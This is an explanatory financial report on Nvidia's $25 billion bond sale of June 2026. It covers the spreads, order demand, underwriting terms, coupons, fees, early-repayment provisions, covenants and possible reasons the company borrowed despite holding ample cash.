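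Alphabet also sold shares. In early June 2026 it raised $84.75 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, in what Mealha describes as the largest share sale on record. A company never has to repay money raised by selling shares, but new shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The sale was a marked change for the large cloud companies, which had spent years buying back their own shares.

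### Spreads by June 2026

The next table compares spreads, in basis points, on three bond sales. Meta's spreads come from PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge* and Alphabet's from MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026).

| Maturity | Meta, August 2024 | Meta, October 2025 | Alphabet, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | | | 27 |
| 5 years | | 50 | 43 |
| 7 years | 70 | 70 | 53 |
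| 10 years | 80 | 78 | 63 |
| 20 years | | 88 | 75 |
| 30 years | 115 | 98 | 83 |
| 40 years | 130 | 110 | 95 |

Meta borrowed nearly three times as much in October 2025 as in August 2024, and paid the same spread or less at every maturity common to both sales. But its existing bonds were already losing value. The spread on its bond due in 2054 widened by 20 basis points during October, and half of that increase came on the day of the new sale.

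Spreads on new bonds then rose as well, for Meta in April and for Alphabet in May, when it sold euro bonds at wider spreads than it had in November for the same maturities. Alphabet also had to offer buyers an average of 8.8 basis points more than its existing bonds yielded, up from 7.8 in its previous euro sale. Across Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle, the median spread was about 10 basis points higher in 2026 (with data into July) than in 2025 for short, medium and very long bonds alike (Murugaboopathy, 2026). An extra 10 basis points on $25 billion of bonds costs $25 million a year, a trivial amount for any of these companies.

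Investors seem to have wanted more compensation for the large cloud companies' long bonds in particular. On 9 February, the day of Alphabet's dollar sale, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher sold ten-year bonds at a spread of 70 basis points, 7 more than Alphabet, but both companies paid 75 on twenty-year bonds. One day's sales are weak evidence, but PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* also found that the gap between ten-year and thirty-year spreads at the large technology borrowers was diverging from the gap at other non-financial companies. The large supply of long bonds is a likely reason. TwentyFour Asset Management calculated that 41% of the bonds these borrowers sold in 2025 and 2026 had maturities of more than 15 years, against 16% in an index of US corporate bonds.

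Alphabet's February sale was the closest comparison for the banks preparing Nvidia's. S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step above Nvidia, and Meta AA-, one step below. Market conditions were similar too, because news of a framework deal between the US and Iran had brought investment-grade spreads down to their lowest since early February. Nvidia paid spreads of 50 basis points for ten years and 65 for thirty, compared with Alphabet's 63 and 83, although going by ratings alone it should have paid slightly more than Alphabet.

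## How the bonds were sold, 15 to 18 June 2026

Nvidia announced the sale, collected orders and set the price of all seven series in one day, Monday 15 June. It could move that fast because it had a shelf registration, a standing filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US markets regulator) that lets a large company sell bonds at short notice. Buyers paid for the bonds and received them three days later.

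### The preliminary prospectus and the first price

On the morning of 15 June Nvidia filed a preliminary prospectus for seven series of bonds due between 2028 and 2056. It left the amounts and interest rates blank, as is normal, because a company can't set them until it knows what investors will accept. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were the bookrunners, the banks that run the sale, collect the orders and share out the bonds. Citigroup and HSBC had smaller roles.

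People involved in the sale told Bloomberg that Nvidia wanted to raise at least $20 billion and that the banks were marketing the thirty-year bond at about 90 basis points over Treasuries. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021 seeks $20bn+*, rightly treated both numbers as early market talk but wrongly said that most of the money would refinance old debt. Nvidia had only $8.5 billion of old bonds, less than half of $20 billion.

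### How orders brought the spread down

The banks usually start with a spread somewhat higher than they expect the borrower to pay. Many investors include in their bids the lowest spread they will accept, so the banks can announce a lower spread and see who drops out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors would buy $12 billion of the thirty-year bond at a spread of 90 basis points, $9 billion at 75, $6 billion at 65 and $3 billion at 55. Nvidia wants to sell $3.5 billion. The banks could cut the spread to 65 and still have more than enough buyers, but at 55 some bonds would go unsold. Banks rarely set the lowest spread that would sell all the bonds, because investors whose new bonds lose value on the first day will bid more cautiously next time.

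Nvidia's thirty-year bond sold at a spread of 65 basis points, 25 basis points (0.25%) less than the banks had first offered. On $3.5 billion of debt, that reduction saves Nvidia $8.75 million a year. The savings total $262.5 million over thirty years, worth about $126 million in June 2026 if discounted at the bond's own yield. The annual saving is very small for Nvidia, which earned that much operating profit about every 21 minutes in the April quarter.

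Even that figure probably overstates how much strong demand saved Nvidia. Amazon's banks cut the spread on its forty-year bond by 30 basis points in November 2025. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, they cut the spread on its fifty-year bond by 25, from 155 to 130, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*. Cuts of similar size in such different markets suggest that much of the reduction is routine and that the banks never expected Nvidia to pay a spread of 90.

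### The $85 billion of orders

Nvidia's filings on the sale don't include a total for orders. The $85 billion figure comes from anonymous sources who spoke to news agencies. Reuters attributed it to one source familiar with the matter. Mealha, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that orders reached "as high as" that amount. The two agencies may have spoken to the same person, so their agreement only weakly confirms the figure. People close to a sale also have a reason to tell reporters that demand is strong.

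Orders of $85 billion were 3.4 times the $25 billion of bonds sold. If all those orders had stood, investors would have received an average of 29 cents of bonds for each dollar they bid. Banks don't share bonds out evenly, though, and tend to favour investors they expect to hold the bonds for a long time.

A fund that wants $100 million of bonds and expects to receive 29% of its order has to order about $340 million. If every investor did this, $25 billion of real demand would produce $85 billion of orders. That is the extreme case, since a fund that orders too much may end up with more bonds than it wants if others withdraw. But nobody can tell from the ratio of orders to bonds sold how much of the $85 billion exceeded what investors wanted to buy.

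The $85 billion was also a peak, and orders usually fall as the banks cut the spread. A chart in *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, ranks the largest final order books for investment-grade dollar bonds as of 11 March 2026. Amazon is first with $119 billion, down 6% from a peak of $126 billion, and Meta is second with $116 billion, down 7% from $125 billion. Amazon's sale of November 2025 lost about half its orders. If Nvidia had lost the same share as Amazon did in March, it would have kept about $80 billion of orders, or 3.2 times the bonds on offer. If it had lost half, orders would still have been 1.7 times the bonds on offer.

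The table compares Nvidia's sale with other large dollar bond sales by technology companies. MUFG's chart gives no sale dates, but only one sale by each company matches it.

| Date | Company | Amount | Peak orders | Ratio at peak | Final orders | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | $18 billion | $88 billion | 4.9 | – | – |
| October 2025 | Meta | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 | $116 billion | 3.9 |
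| November 2025 | Alphabet | $17.5 billion | $90 billion | 5.1 | – | – |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion | $80 billion | 5.3 | about $40 billion | 2.7 |
| February 2026 | Oracle | $25 billion | – | – | $109 billion | 4.4 |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | $20 billion | $103 billion | 5.2 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Amazon | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 | $119 billion | 3.2 |
| April 2026 | Meta | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 | – | – |
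| June 2026 | Nvidia | $25 billion | $85 billion | 3.4 | – | – |
| July 2026 | Amazon | $25 billion | – | – | about $62 billion | 2.5 |

Nvidia's peak ratio is tied with Amazon's in March for the lowest in the table, so TechRepublic overstated demand by calling it "overwhelming". Nvidia's total orders were also too small for MUFG's list of nine order books, the smallest of which is $101 billion.

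However, a high ratio doesn't mean investors trust a borrower more. Oracle, the software and cloud company, had higher ratios than Nvidia in both its bond sales, yet its bonds had been "trading like junk" for weeks before the second, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). The day before that sale, Oracle had reassured investors by announcing that it would also raise about $25 billion in equity.

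Oracle also paid more. Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) reported a spread of 137 basis points on the forty-year bond in Oracle's first sale. Amazon paid 85 on its forty-year bond two months later. A higher spread attracts more bids. Nvidia received bids for 3.4 times the bonds on offer while paying a spread of just 65 basis points on its thirty-year bond, and that low spread is better evidence of investors' confidence than the ratio of bids to bonds.

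Amazon's bond sale in July, three weeks after Nvidia's, was also a surprise and also raised $25 billion. Orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in Amazon's March sale (Gerut, 2026, *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*). The 3.2 matches final orders in March rather than their peak, so the 2.5 is probably a final ratio too and shouldn't be compared directly with Nvidia's 3.4.

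Amazon still had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. "Investors are pushing back," Bank of America wrote, though it did not think this was very significant yet. By then Amazon had sold $92 billion of debt in 2026, while Nvidia had not sold a bond in five years. Funds that already held a lot of Amazon's debt had much less reason to want more.

### From $20 billion to $25 billion

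Nvidia used the orders to borrow more as well as to pay less. One of Reuters' sources said the company had first wanted $20 billion. But CNBC had reported before the final terms were known that the sale might reach $25 billion, so Nvidia and its banks had probably planned for the larger amount from the start.

One of the people who spoke to Reuters said Nvidia capped the sale at $25 billion to keep its spreads low, unlike the large cloud companies, which were borrowing to pay for AI investments. This explanation is flattering to Nvidia and comes from one unnamed source, but it makes economic sense. In the invented example above, the banks could sell $3.5 billion of thirty-year bonds at 65 basis points. To sell $7 billion, they would have to raise the spread back to 75, and Nvidia would pay the extra 10 basis points on all $7 billion, including the $3.5 billion it could have sold at 65.

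Amazon, with the same peak ratio of 3.4, made a different choice in March and raised $37 billion, at least $7 billion more than it had planned. It needed the money for data centres, while Nvidia could turn lenders away.

Demand for Nvidia's bonds came mainly from the United States, one of Reuters' sources said. Nvidia sold only dollar bonds, while Alphabet and Amazon had sought foreign lenders in those lenders' own currencies. The speed of the sale may also have limited foreign demand. When it is 9 a.m. in New York, it is 10 p.m. in Tokyo, so a Japanese insurer that had heard nothing beforehand would have had little time to get approval for a bid.

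### Why some reports still say $20 billion

The preliminary prospectus gave no amount, so the first reports relied on what people had told Bloomberg and CNBC. One of these, *NVIDIA Also Turns to Debt* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Financial News, gave the $20 billion figure and noted that Nvidia had not specified an amount. It appeared at 5:57 a.m. on 16 June in Seoul (4:57 p.m. on 15 June in New York), about half an hour before the cut-off time, set in Nvidia's contract with its banks, for giving investors the terms.

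Some outlets never fully updated their reports of the sale's size. Axios published an article on 16 June that still described a $20 billion sale. TechRepublic added the correct amount at the top of its article but left the old text underneath, including a line saying that the final size was still to come. Reuters updated its story throughout the day, and by the sixth update it had the final figure of $25 billion. The authoritative figure is in Nvidia's filing of 18 June, where the seven series add up to $25 billion.

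### The sale's rank and the share price

The $25 billion sale was five times the size of either of Nvidia's previous two, but well short of a record. Treasury & Risk reported that Amazon's $37 billion sale in March was the fourth-largest US corporate bond sale ever and the largest that did not pay for a takeover. Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025 was also larger than Nvidia's, which therefore ranked sixth at best, and probably lower. Among dollar sales in 2026 up to that day, Nvidia's tied for second with Oracle's in February and Meta's in April.

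Nvidia's shares rose on the day of the sale, by 3.3% according to Reuters and by 3.5%, to $212.45, according to Mealha. The bond sale can't explain much of the rise because, by either figure, it added more than $160 billion to the company's market value. That is over six times what Nvidia borrowed, and the interest it saved was tiny by comparison. The rise does show that the new debt didn't alarm shareholders.

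### Signing and delivery

Nvidia signed the underwriting agreement on 15 June with the three lead banks, which acted for all five. The five banks agreed to buy all the bonds from Nvidia at slightly less than the public price and resell them to investors. Goldman Sachs took $7.25 billion, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley $7 billion each, and Citigroup and HSBC $1.875 billion each. Orders far exceeded the bonds on offer, so the banks ran little risk of being left with any.

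Until the bonds were delivered, the banks could refuse to pay for them if a rating agency downgraded Nvidia's debt or announced a review for a possible downgrade. They could also pull out if the lead banks judged that a war, a market shutdown or another crisis made it impracticable to go ahead.

The agreement also set out what would happen if a bank failed to pay for its share of the bonds. Each bank was responsible only for its own share, but Nvidia could make the others cover a shortfall of up to one-eleventh of the total, about $2.3 billion. Citigroup's or HSBC's share was small enough to be covered this way. If one of the three lead banks had failed to pay, the lead banks would have had 36 hours to find another buyer, and then Nvidia would have had another 36. If neither had found one, the agreement would have ended.

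Nvidia filed the final prospectus on 17 June. Its agreement with the banks set delivery of the bonds for 9:30 a.m. New York time on 18 June. The banks would wire the money to Nvidia and receive the bonds electronically through the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central records for most US securities. Nvidia confirmed that day that it had completed the sale.

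## The terms of the seven series and what they cost Nvidia

The bonds Nvidia delivered on 18 June cost it about $1.21 billion a year in interest, roughly what it earned in operating profit every two days that spring. The table shows the terms of each series, taken from Nvidia's term sheet, as they were set on 15 June after the day's bidding. The averages in the last row give more weight to the larger series.

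| Maturity date | Amount | Coupon | Yield | Treasury yield | Spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2028 | $3.5 billion | 4.250% | 4.273% | 4.073% | 20 |
| 15 June 2029 | $3.5 billion | 4.350% | 4.367% | 4.117% | 25 |
| 15 June 2031 | $4.0 billion | 4.500% | 4.543% | 4.193% | 35 |
| 15 June 2033 | $3.5 billion | 4.750% | 4.776% | 4.326% | 45 |
| 15 June 2036 | $4.0 billion | 4.950% | 4.973% | 4.473% | 50 |
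| 15 June 2046 | $3.0 billion | 5.550% | 5.581% | 4.981% | 60 |
| 15 June 2056 | $3.5 billion | 5.625% | 5.628% | 4.978% | 65 |
| Average 10.7 years | Total $25.0 billion | 4.83% | 4.86% | 4.43% | 42.5 |

In every row the Treasury yield plus the spread equals the yield, and the coupon is a round number slightly below it.

### The interest bill

At their coupon rates, the seven series carry total interest of $1,208.6 million a year, or 4.83% of $25 billion. The first half-yearly payment, due on 15 December 2026, is about $594 million, slightly less than the next ones because interest only began on 18 June.

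Nvidia's yearly interest bill falls as the bonds mature, to $908 million after June 2029, $561 million after June 2033 and $197 million for the last ten years, when only the thirty-year bond remains. If Nvidia repays nothing early, it will pay $14.0 billion of interest in all, including $5.9 billion on the thirty-year bond.

Nvidia has to repay $14.5 billion, well over half the money, within seven years. The average maturity of 10.7 years is a little misleading because the $6.5 billion borrowed for twenty and thirty years raises it.

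Borrowing for longer cost more. If Nvidia could have sold all $25 billion as two-year bonds at 4.25%, it would have paid about $146 million less a year. But it would have had to repay the $25 billion in June 2028, probably by borrowing again at whatever rate investors then wanted.

Two of the new series mature on the same days as bonds that Nvidia sold in 2021. On 15 June 2028, for example, Nvidia must repay $3.5 billion of the new bonds, which pay 4.25%, and $1.25 billion of the old ones, which pay 1.55%. To match the new bond's yield in June 2026, the old bond would have had to sell for about $948 per $1,000 of face value.

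The sale roughly quadrupled Nvidia's total bond debt, to $33.5 billion, and raised the yearly interest on those bonds sixfold, to about $1.45 billion. The repayments are well spread out. The most due in any one year is $5.25 billion, in 2031, which is about a tenth of Nvidia's free cash flow in the April quarter.

### The cost of the spread

Nvidia pays an average of 42.5 basis points more than the US government did to borrow for similar periods. On $25 billion, the difference is $106 million a year, or less than 9% of the total cost of the debt.

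The spread rises with each longer maturity, from 20 basis points for two years to 65 for thirty. Spreads also rose with maturity on the bonds Nvidia sold in 2021, from 15 basis points for two years to 25 for three, 40 for seven and 55 for ten, according to Nvidia's term sheet.

A company as strong as Nvidia was in 2026 is very unlikely to default within two years, but its prospects twenty years ahead are much harder to judge. Its chips could lose their lead, or it could take on far more debt. A very high credit rating can also fall much further than it can rise. If lenders instead thought Nvidia equally likely to default in every future year, default risk alone would give about the same spread at every maturity.

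The spreads show roughly how much more lenders charged for the distant years. A ten-year spread is an average over ten years. If lenders charged 20 basis points a year for the first two years, they had to charge about 58 for each of the next eight to average 50. To average 65 over thirty years, they then had to charge about 73 for each of the last twenty. These figures ignore discounting, which would raise the later ones somewhat. For a company close to default, the pattern can reverse because default is most likely in the next year or two.

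Long bonds also lose more value when investors become nervous. If Nvidia's spread rose by 10 basis points at every maturity soon after the sale, $1,000 of the two-year bond would lose about $2 and $1,000 of the thirty-year bond about $14. An investor who might need to sell before maturity will want extra yield for that risk, even if they are sure Nvidia will pay.

Default risk can't explain the whole spread. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, as in the earlier CDS example, the three-year spread of 25 basis points implies a default chance of about 0.42% a year, or 1.2% over three years. In S&P's statistics, only 0.91% of BBB-rated companies defaulted within three years, and BBB is six steps below Nvidia's rating. For the thirty-year bond, the same method gives a 28% chance of default by 2056. Much of the spread must therefore compensate lenders for uncertainty and for holding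 a bond that is harder to sell than a Treasury.

### The banks' fee

At the prices in Nvidia's term sheet, investors paid $24,964.13 million for all seven series. Nvidia's net proceeds were $24,916.78 million. The five banks kept the difference of $47.35 million as their fee, which the term sheet doesn't state.

The underwriting agreement, which Nvidia filed on 18 June, confirms this, because it gives the price the banks paid for each series.

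| Series due | Price to investors | Price the banks paid | Fee | Fee in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 99.957% | 99.877% | 0.08% | $2.80 million |
| 2029 | 99.953% | 99.853% | 0.10% | $3.50 million |
| 2031 | 99.810% | 99.690% | 0.12% | $4.80 million |
| 2033 | 99.847% | 99.697% | 0.15% | $5.25 million |
| 2036 | 99.821% | 99.621% | 0.20% | $8.00 million |
| 2046 | 99.630% | 99.330% | 0.30% | $9.00 million |
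| 2056 | 99.957% | 99.557% | 0.40% | $14.00 million |
| All seven | | | 0.19% | $47.35 million |

(The subtraction doesn't work for the 2021 sale. The "net proceeds" on that term sheet are exactly what investors paid, so they can't include any deduction for the banks.)

The thirty-year bond raised 14% of the money but accounted for 30% of the fees. The banks would have lost more on a long bond than on a short one if prices had fallen before they could resell it. If each bank kept the whole fee on the bonds it bought, Goldman Sachs earned $13.7 million, and Citigroup and HSBC earned about $3.6 million each.

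Nvidia pays the fee only once. Spread over the life of each bond, it adds between 2.5 and 4 basis points to the yearly cost. Nvidia also agreed to pay its own lawyers, its accountants and the rating agencies, while the banks pay their own lawyers.

Because of the fee and the small discounts on the bonds, Nvidia received $83 million less than the $25 billion it has to repay.

### How early repayment works

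Nvidia may repay any series early, in whole or in part, if it gives holders 10 to 60 days' notice. Every series except the two-year bond has a date from which Nvidia may repay at face value plus the interest owed so far. That date is one month before maturity for the three-year and five-year bonds, two months before for the seven-year bond, three months before for the ten-year bond and six months before for the two longest.

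Before that date, Nvidia has to compensate holders for the interest they would lose. For the ten-year bond, the calculation works like this:

1. List the payments still to come, as if the bond matured on 15 March 2036, the date from which Nvidia may repay at face value.
2. Three working days before the repayment, find the yield on Treasury debt that runs from the repayment date to 15 March 2036, using the Federal Reserve's published figures.
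3. Add 10 basis points. (The two-year and three-year bonds use 5.)
4. Discount the payments at that rate and add them up.
5. Pay the holder this sum or the face value, whichever is larger, plus any interest owed so far.

Bond investors call this a make-whole provision. Suppose Nvidia wants to repay the ten-year bond on 15 June 2027, just after paying that day's interest, and the Treasury yield has fallen by one percentage point, from 4.473% to 3.473%. Adding 10 basis points gives a discount rate of 3.573% a year, or 1.7865% per half-year. For each $1,000 of face value, the holder still expects seventeen half-yearly payments of $24.75. On 15 March 2036 the holder would also get $1,000 plus three months' interest of $12.375. The repayment price is:

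24.75/1.017865 + 24.75/1.017865² + … + 24.75/1.017865¹⁷ + 1,012.375/1.017865¹⁷·⁵ = $1,102.73

Nvidia would have to pay about $4.41 billion to retire $4 billion of bonds.

That would be a bad deal for Nvidia. If its spread were still 50 basis points, the bond would yield 3.973% and trade at about $1,073 per $1,000 of face value. Repaying early would give holders $29 more than that, or about $118 million on the whole series. A new bond at 3.973% would have a lower coupon, but Nvidia would have to borrow more to cover the repayment, and the extra debt would outweigh the interest saved.

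The gap arises because the formula adds only 10 basis points to the Treasury yield, while Nvidia must pay investors a larger spread. Refinancing would save money only if Nvidia could borrow at a spread of less than about 10 basis points, and in June 2026 it paid twice that to borrow for just two years. Nvidia therefore has little to gain from refinancing when rates fall, unlike an American homeowner with an ordinary fixed-rate mortgage, who can usually refinance without a penalty.

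If the Treasury yield rose by one percentage point instead, the formula would give about $957, so the holder would get the $1,000 minimum. The market price would be about $930. Nvidia would pay about $70 more than that and give up a loan at 4.95% when new borrowing cost almost 6%.

From 15 March 2036, three months before the ten-year bond matures, Nvidia can repay it at face value plus the interest owed, whatever has happened to interest rates. This lets Nvidia choose a good moment in those three months to replace the debt, though it could save little interest by doing so. If it could borrow at 3.973%, repaying the $4 billion three months early would save about $10 million.

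Nvidia had more freedom to repay its short bonds from 2021 early, because it could repay the two-year and three-year bonds at face value a year before they matured. Buyers of the 2026 bonds are entitled to interest for nearly the whole term, or to compensation if Nvidia repays the bonds earlier.

### What holders can claim

The new bonds are "senior unsecured" debt. Senior means their holders would rank equally with Nvidia's other ordinary lenders in a bankruptcy, including holders of its older bonds, and would be paid before shareholders. Unsecured means they have no claim on specific assets, such as buildings, patents or chips. A lender with a claim on one of those assets would be paid first from its value.

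Holders also rank behind the creditors of Nvidia's subsidiaries, because the borrower is the parent company, NVIDIA Corporation, and the subsidiaries own part of the business. The underwriting agreement names three significant subsidiaries: NVIDIA International in Delaware, NVIDIA Singapore and Mellanox Technologies in Israel. If a subsidiary with $10 billion of assets and $4 billion of debts were liquidated, its creditors would take the $4 billion. At most $6 billion would go to the parent, where bondholders could claim a share.

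Like the older bonds, the new ones don't limit Nvidia's borrowing or require it to hold a minimum amount of cash, so nothing in them prevents it from spending the $25 billion on its own shares. Nvidia can also enlarge any of the seven series later without telling the holders in advance or asking for their consent.

Only one significant covenant, or promise about how the company will behave, protects the holders. Under it, if Nvidia merges into another company or transfers substantially all its assets to one, that company must take over the bonds. Nvidia must also give Computershare, the trustee that represents the holders, a certificate from a company officer and a lawyer's opinion that the deal complies. Computershare may treat these as conclusive. The covenant doesn't require the new company to be as creditworthy as Nvidia.

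A holder who thinks Nvidia has broken a promise must generally notify the trustee before suing. Owners of at least 25% of that series ($1 billion for the ten-year bond) must then ask the trustee to act and offer to cover its costs, and the trustee has 60 days to respond. US law makes an exception for missed payments, over which any holder can sue alone.

Foreign holders carry one more risk. If the United States taxed the interest they receive, Nvidia would not make up the difference.

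### Protections missing from the new bonds

Buyers of the seven series got less protection than owners of Nvidia's older bonds. Most clearly, the 2026 term sheet gives the new holders no right to be repaid at 101% of face value after a takeover.

The older right required both a takeover and a fall below investment grade, so a takeover by a strong company would not have triggered it. Under NVIDIA's *Officers' Certificate* (2016), a takeover included someone buying more than half of Nvidia's voting shares.

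In the worst case, though, the right was valuable. Suppose a heavily indebted buyer took over Nvidia soon after the June 2026 sale, and the spread on the new ten-year bond jumped from 50 to 300 basis points. The value of $1,000 of the new bonds would fall to about $824. An owner of $1,000 of the older bonds could demand $1,010, and paying these owners would leave less cash for everyone else.

Such a takeover was close to unthinkable in June 2026, when Nvidia's shares were worth about $5.1 trillion. In 2016 the company was much smaller and had S&P's lowest investment-grade rating, so lenders had good reason to insist on the clause. The missing right could matter again over thirty years. There is no good way to tell what investors charged for giving it up, because Nvidia's credit ratings had also improved greatly since 2021.

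The new bonds also lack the older limit on pledging assets. Under the 2016 terms, if Nvidia pledged certain important property to another lender, it generally had to give bondholders an equal claim on it. If Nvidia now pledged property covered by the remaining older bonds, their holders would share the claim, but holders of the new bonds would not. The new holders probably lose little in practice, since Nvidia owns relatively little property that a lender would want.

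The coupons also stay fixed until maturity if a rating agency downgrades Nvidia, whereas some companies promise to pay more interest after a downgrade. If a downgrade added 20 basis points to the spread on the new ten-year bond, its price would fall by about 1.5%. Holders of the $4 billion series would have a paper loss of about $62 million, while Nvidia would still pay $198 million a year in interest.

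## Why Nvidia borrowed when it had cash

Nvidia took on $1.21 billion a year in interest while it held $50.3 billion of cash and debt securities and had an unused $25 billion commercial paper programme. Only two reasons came from people involved in the sale. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the money was for general corporate purposes, including repaying old notes. An unnamed Reuters source said the main reason was to establish a liquid benchmark for the cost of Nvidia's credit. The other explanations are inferences from Nvidia's accounts, which can make a motive more or less likely but can't confirm it.

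Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, would know why the company borrowed, but she did not mention the bonds in her statement in the results release of 17 November. The statement, made when she was also interim chief executive, was about the company's products and momentum.

### Repaying old notes

Nvidia had $1 billion of old notes due in September 2026, only 4% of what it borrowed in June. Its other old notes all had lower coupons than any of the new bonds.

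Two of Nvidia's old bond series mature on the same days as new ones. Refinancing just those two would have added $65 million a year to Nvidia's interest payments and given it no extra time to repay.

Nvidia could instead have bought back its old notes in the market, where most traded below face value. It would have booked an accounting profit but made no real saving, because it would have given up the notes' low coupons.

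Nvidia's accounts for 26 July still listed all of the old notes at their full amounts, including those due in September (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia had no reason to repay the September notes early, because its cash was earning more than their 3.20% coupon. It presumably repaid them on the due date, since missing the payment would have been a default.

The July accounts also list the purpose of the June bonds as just "general corporate purposes", with no mention of refinancing. The longer wording in NVIDIA's term sheet was probably meant to keep the option of refinancing open, as similar wording was in 2020, and it doesn't explain why NVIDIA borrowed $25 billion.

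### A market price for Nvidia's credit

A bond is liquid if investors trade it often enough for its price to be reliable. A company with liquid bonds at several maturities can see every day what interest rate lenders would charge it to borrow for two, ten or thirty years. Banks use those rates when they set the terms of its next bond.

Nvidia's old notes were a poor guide to the interest rate it would pay on new debt. None was larger than $2 billion. None matured between June 2031 and April 2040, so none indicated what Nvidia would pay to borrow for ten years. Their low coupons also made them harder to compare with new bonds that sell close to face value.

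The terms of the June sale suggest that Nvidia was preparing to borrow again later. It sold bonds at two, three, five, seven, ten, twenty and thirty years, maturities at which the US Treasury regularly borrows, and made each series $3 billion to $4 billion. A company that only wanted cash at the lowest interest rate would have had little reason to divide the money so evenly. Nvidia also capped the size of the sale. If an unnamed source was right that it wanted to keep its spreads low, the cap supports the same explanation, because a low spread is a better starting point for later borrowing.

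Nvidia may have wanted a benchmark for more than its own borrowing. In August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments, on twenty-year leases. Anyone relying on that guarantee has to judge Nvidia's credit over twenty years, and can use the twenty-year bond Nvidia sold in June as a reference. Neither the spokesperson nor the sources quoted by Reuters made this connection, and Nvidia may not have had the guarantee in mind in June.

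The goal of setting a benchmark explains the range of maturities better than the $25 billion total. Seven series of $1.5 billion each would have given Nvidia a price at every maturity for $10.5 billion, which is $14.5 billion less than it borrowed, though the smaller series would have traded less.

### The cost after tax, compared with cash and shares

Nvidia received $24,896 million from the sale, according to its cash-flow statement, which is about $21 million less than the banks paid for the bonds. The effective interest rates in the July accounts, which include the discounts and the costs of the sale, range from 4.39% for the two-year bond to 5.66% for the thirty-year bond. The average, weighted by the size of each series, is 4.92%.

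Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit. At the US federal rate of 21%, each dollar of interest saves Nvidia 21 cents of tax, so the cost after tax is:

4.92% × (1 − 0.21) = 3.88%

After tax, the interest on the $25 billion comes to about $970 million a year, compared with $1.23 billion before tax. The tax saving could be smaller. Nvidia's tax bill in the first half of fiscal 2027 was only 16.5% of its profit, partly because the US and other countries tax some of its income at less than 21%. If each dollar of interest reduced Nvidia's tax by 16.5 cents, the bonds would cost 4.10% a year after tax.

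The table compares this cost with the yield on Nvidia's cash and the company's earnings yield. The yield on cash is Nvidia's interest income for the six months to 26 July, doubled and divided by its average holding of cash and debt securities. It is approximate because the average uses balances on only three dates. The earnings yield is a year's profit as a percentage of the market value of Nvidia's shares. Here, a year's profit is four times the quarter's profit excluding gains on investments.

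| Measure | Before tax | After 21% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the June bonds | 4.92% | 3.88% |
| Yield on Nvidia's cash and debt securities | about 4.0% | about 3.2% |
| Earnings yield, April quarter's profit at the share price on 15 June | – | 3.5% |
| Earnings yield, July quarter's profit at the average price Nvidia paid for its shares | – | 4.2% |

Nvidia loses about 0.7 percentage points after tax, or roughly $180 million a year, for as long as it holds all the borrowed money in safe securities. The rates in the first two rows aren't directly comparable because the bonds' 3.88% cost is after tax, while the 4.0% earned on the cash is before tax, and Nvidia pays tax on that interest.

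That loss has two causes of similar size. One is the spread Nvidia pays. The other is that it borrowed for an average of 10.7 years, while most of the securities it holds mature within a year and earned less in June than long-term Treasury bonds. If short-term rates rose above 5%, the borrowed cash could start to earn more than it costs.

The comparison with cash shows that Nvidia couldn't profit from the difference in rates by borrowing. But the borrowing wasn't necessarily a mistake. Nvidia may have thought the extra cash was worth $180 million a year, just as a household may keep savings while it has a mortgage.

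Holding the borrowed money costs Nvidia about $230 million a year before tax. To recover that through cheaper borrowing alone, it would have to save 23 basis points a year on $100 billion of later debt. That is more than half of the 42.5 basis points it paid on average in June, so setting a benchmark is unlikely to have justified the whole sale on its own.

Comparing the earnings yield with the after-tax cost of the debt shows only whether buying back shares with borrowed money raises profit per share. It does if the yield is higher. On the profits that Nvidia had published by 15 June, the yield was 3.5% and the after-tax cost of the debt was 3.88%, so the buybacks would have lowered profit per share. On the July quarter's profits, they would have raised it by about a third of a cent, from a yearly rate of $8.82. The increase is small because $25 billion, at about $209 a share, would buy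 120 million shares, or 0.5% of the company, while interest after tax would reduce profit by slightly less than 0.5%.

A rise in profit per share wouldn't prove that the buybacks were worthwhile, because whether the shares were good value at $209 depends on profits over many years. The earnings yield is based on one very good quarter, as if that profit would repeat forever. If Nvidia's profit halved, the yield at the same share price would fall to 2.1%, and the company would still owe the same interest. If profit kept growing, the yield would understate what the shares earn; on the October quarter's profit, it would already have been 5.1% at the same price.

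### A larger reserve

Reuters described the sale as a way to increase Nvidia's liquidity, meaning its cash and the assets it can quickly turn into cash. That reserve grew, but by much less than Nvidia borrowed.

| $ billion | 26 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Marketable debt securities | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| Total reserve | 50.3 | 56.6 |
| Bonds, at face value | 8.5 | 33.5 |
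| Owed to Nvidia by customers | 40.7 | 63.1 |
| Stakes in other companies and funds | 82.5 | 98.9 |

The next table shows where the money went in those three months. Each figure is the amount for the first half of the year minus the amount for the April quarter.

| Three months to 26 July 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow | +21.3 |
| June bonds, after the costs of the sale | +24.9 |
| Buybacks of Nvidia's own shares | −19.7 |
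| Stakes in other companies, less sales | −8.6 |
| Dividends | −6.0 |
| Groq licence | −2.9 |
| Taxes on employees' share awards | −2.4 |
| Acquisitions and other items | −0.3 |
| Change in cash and debt securities | +6.3 |

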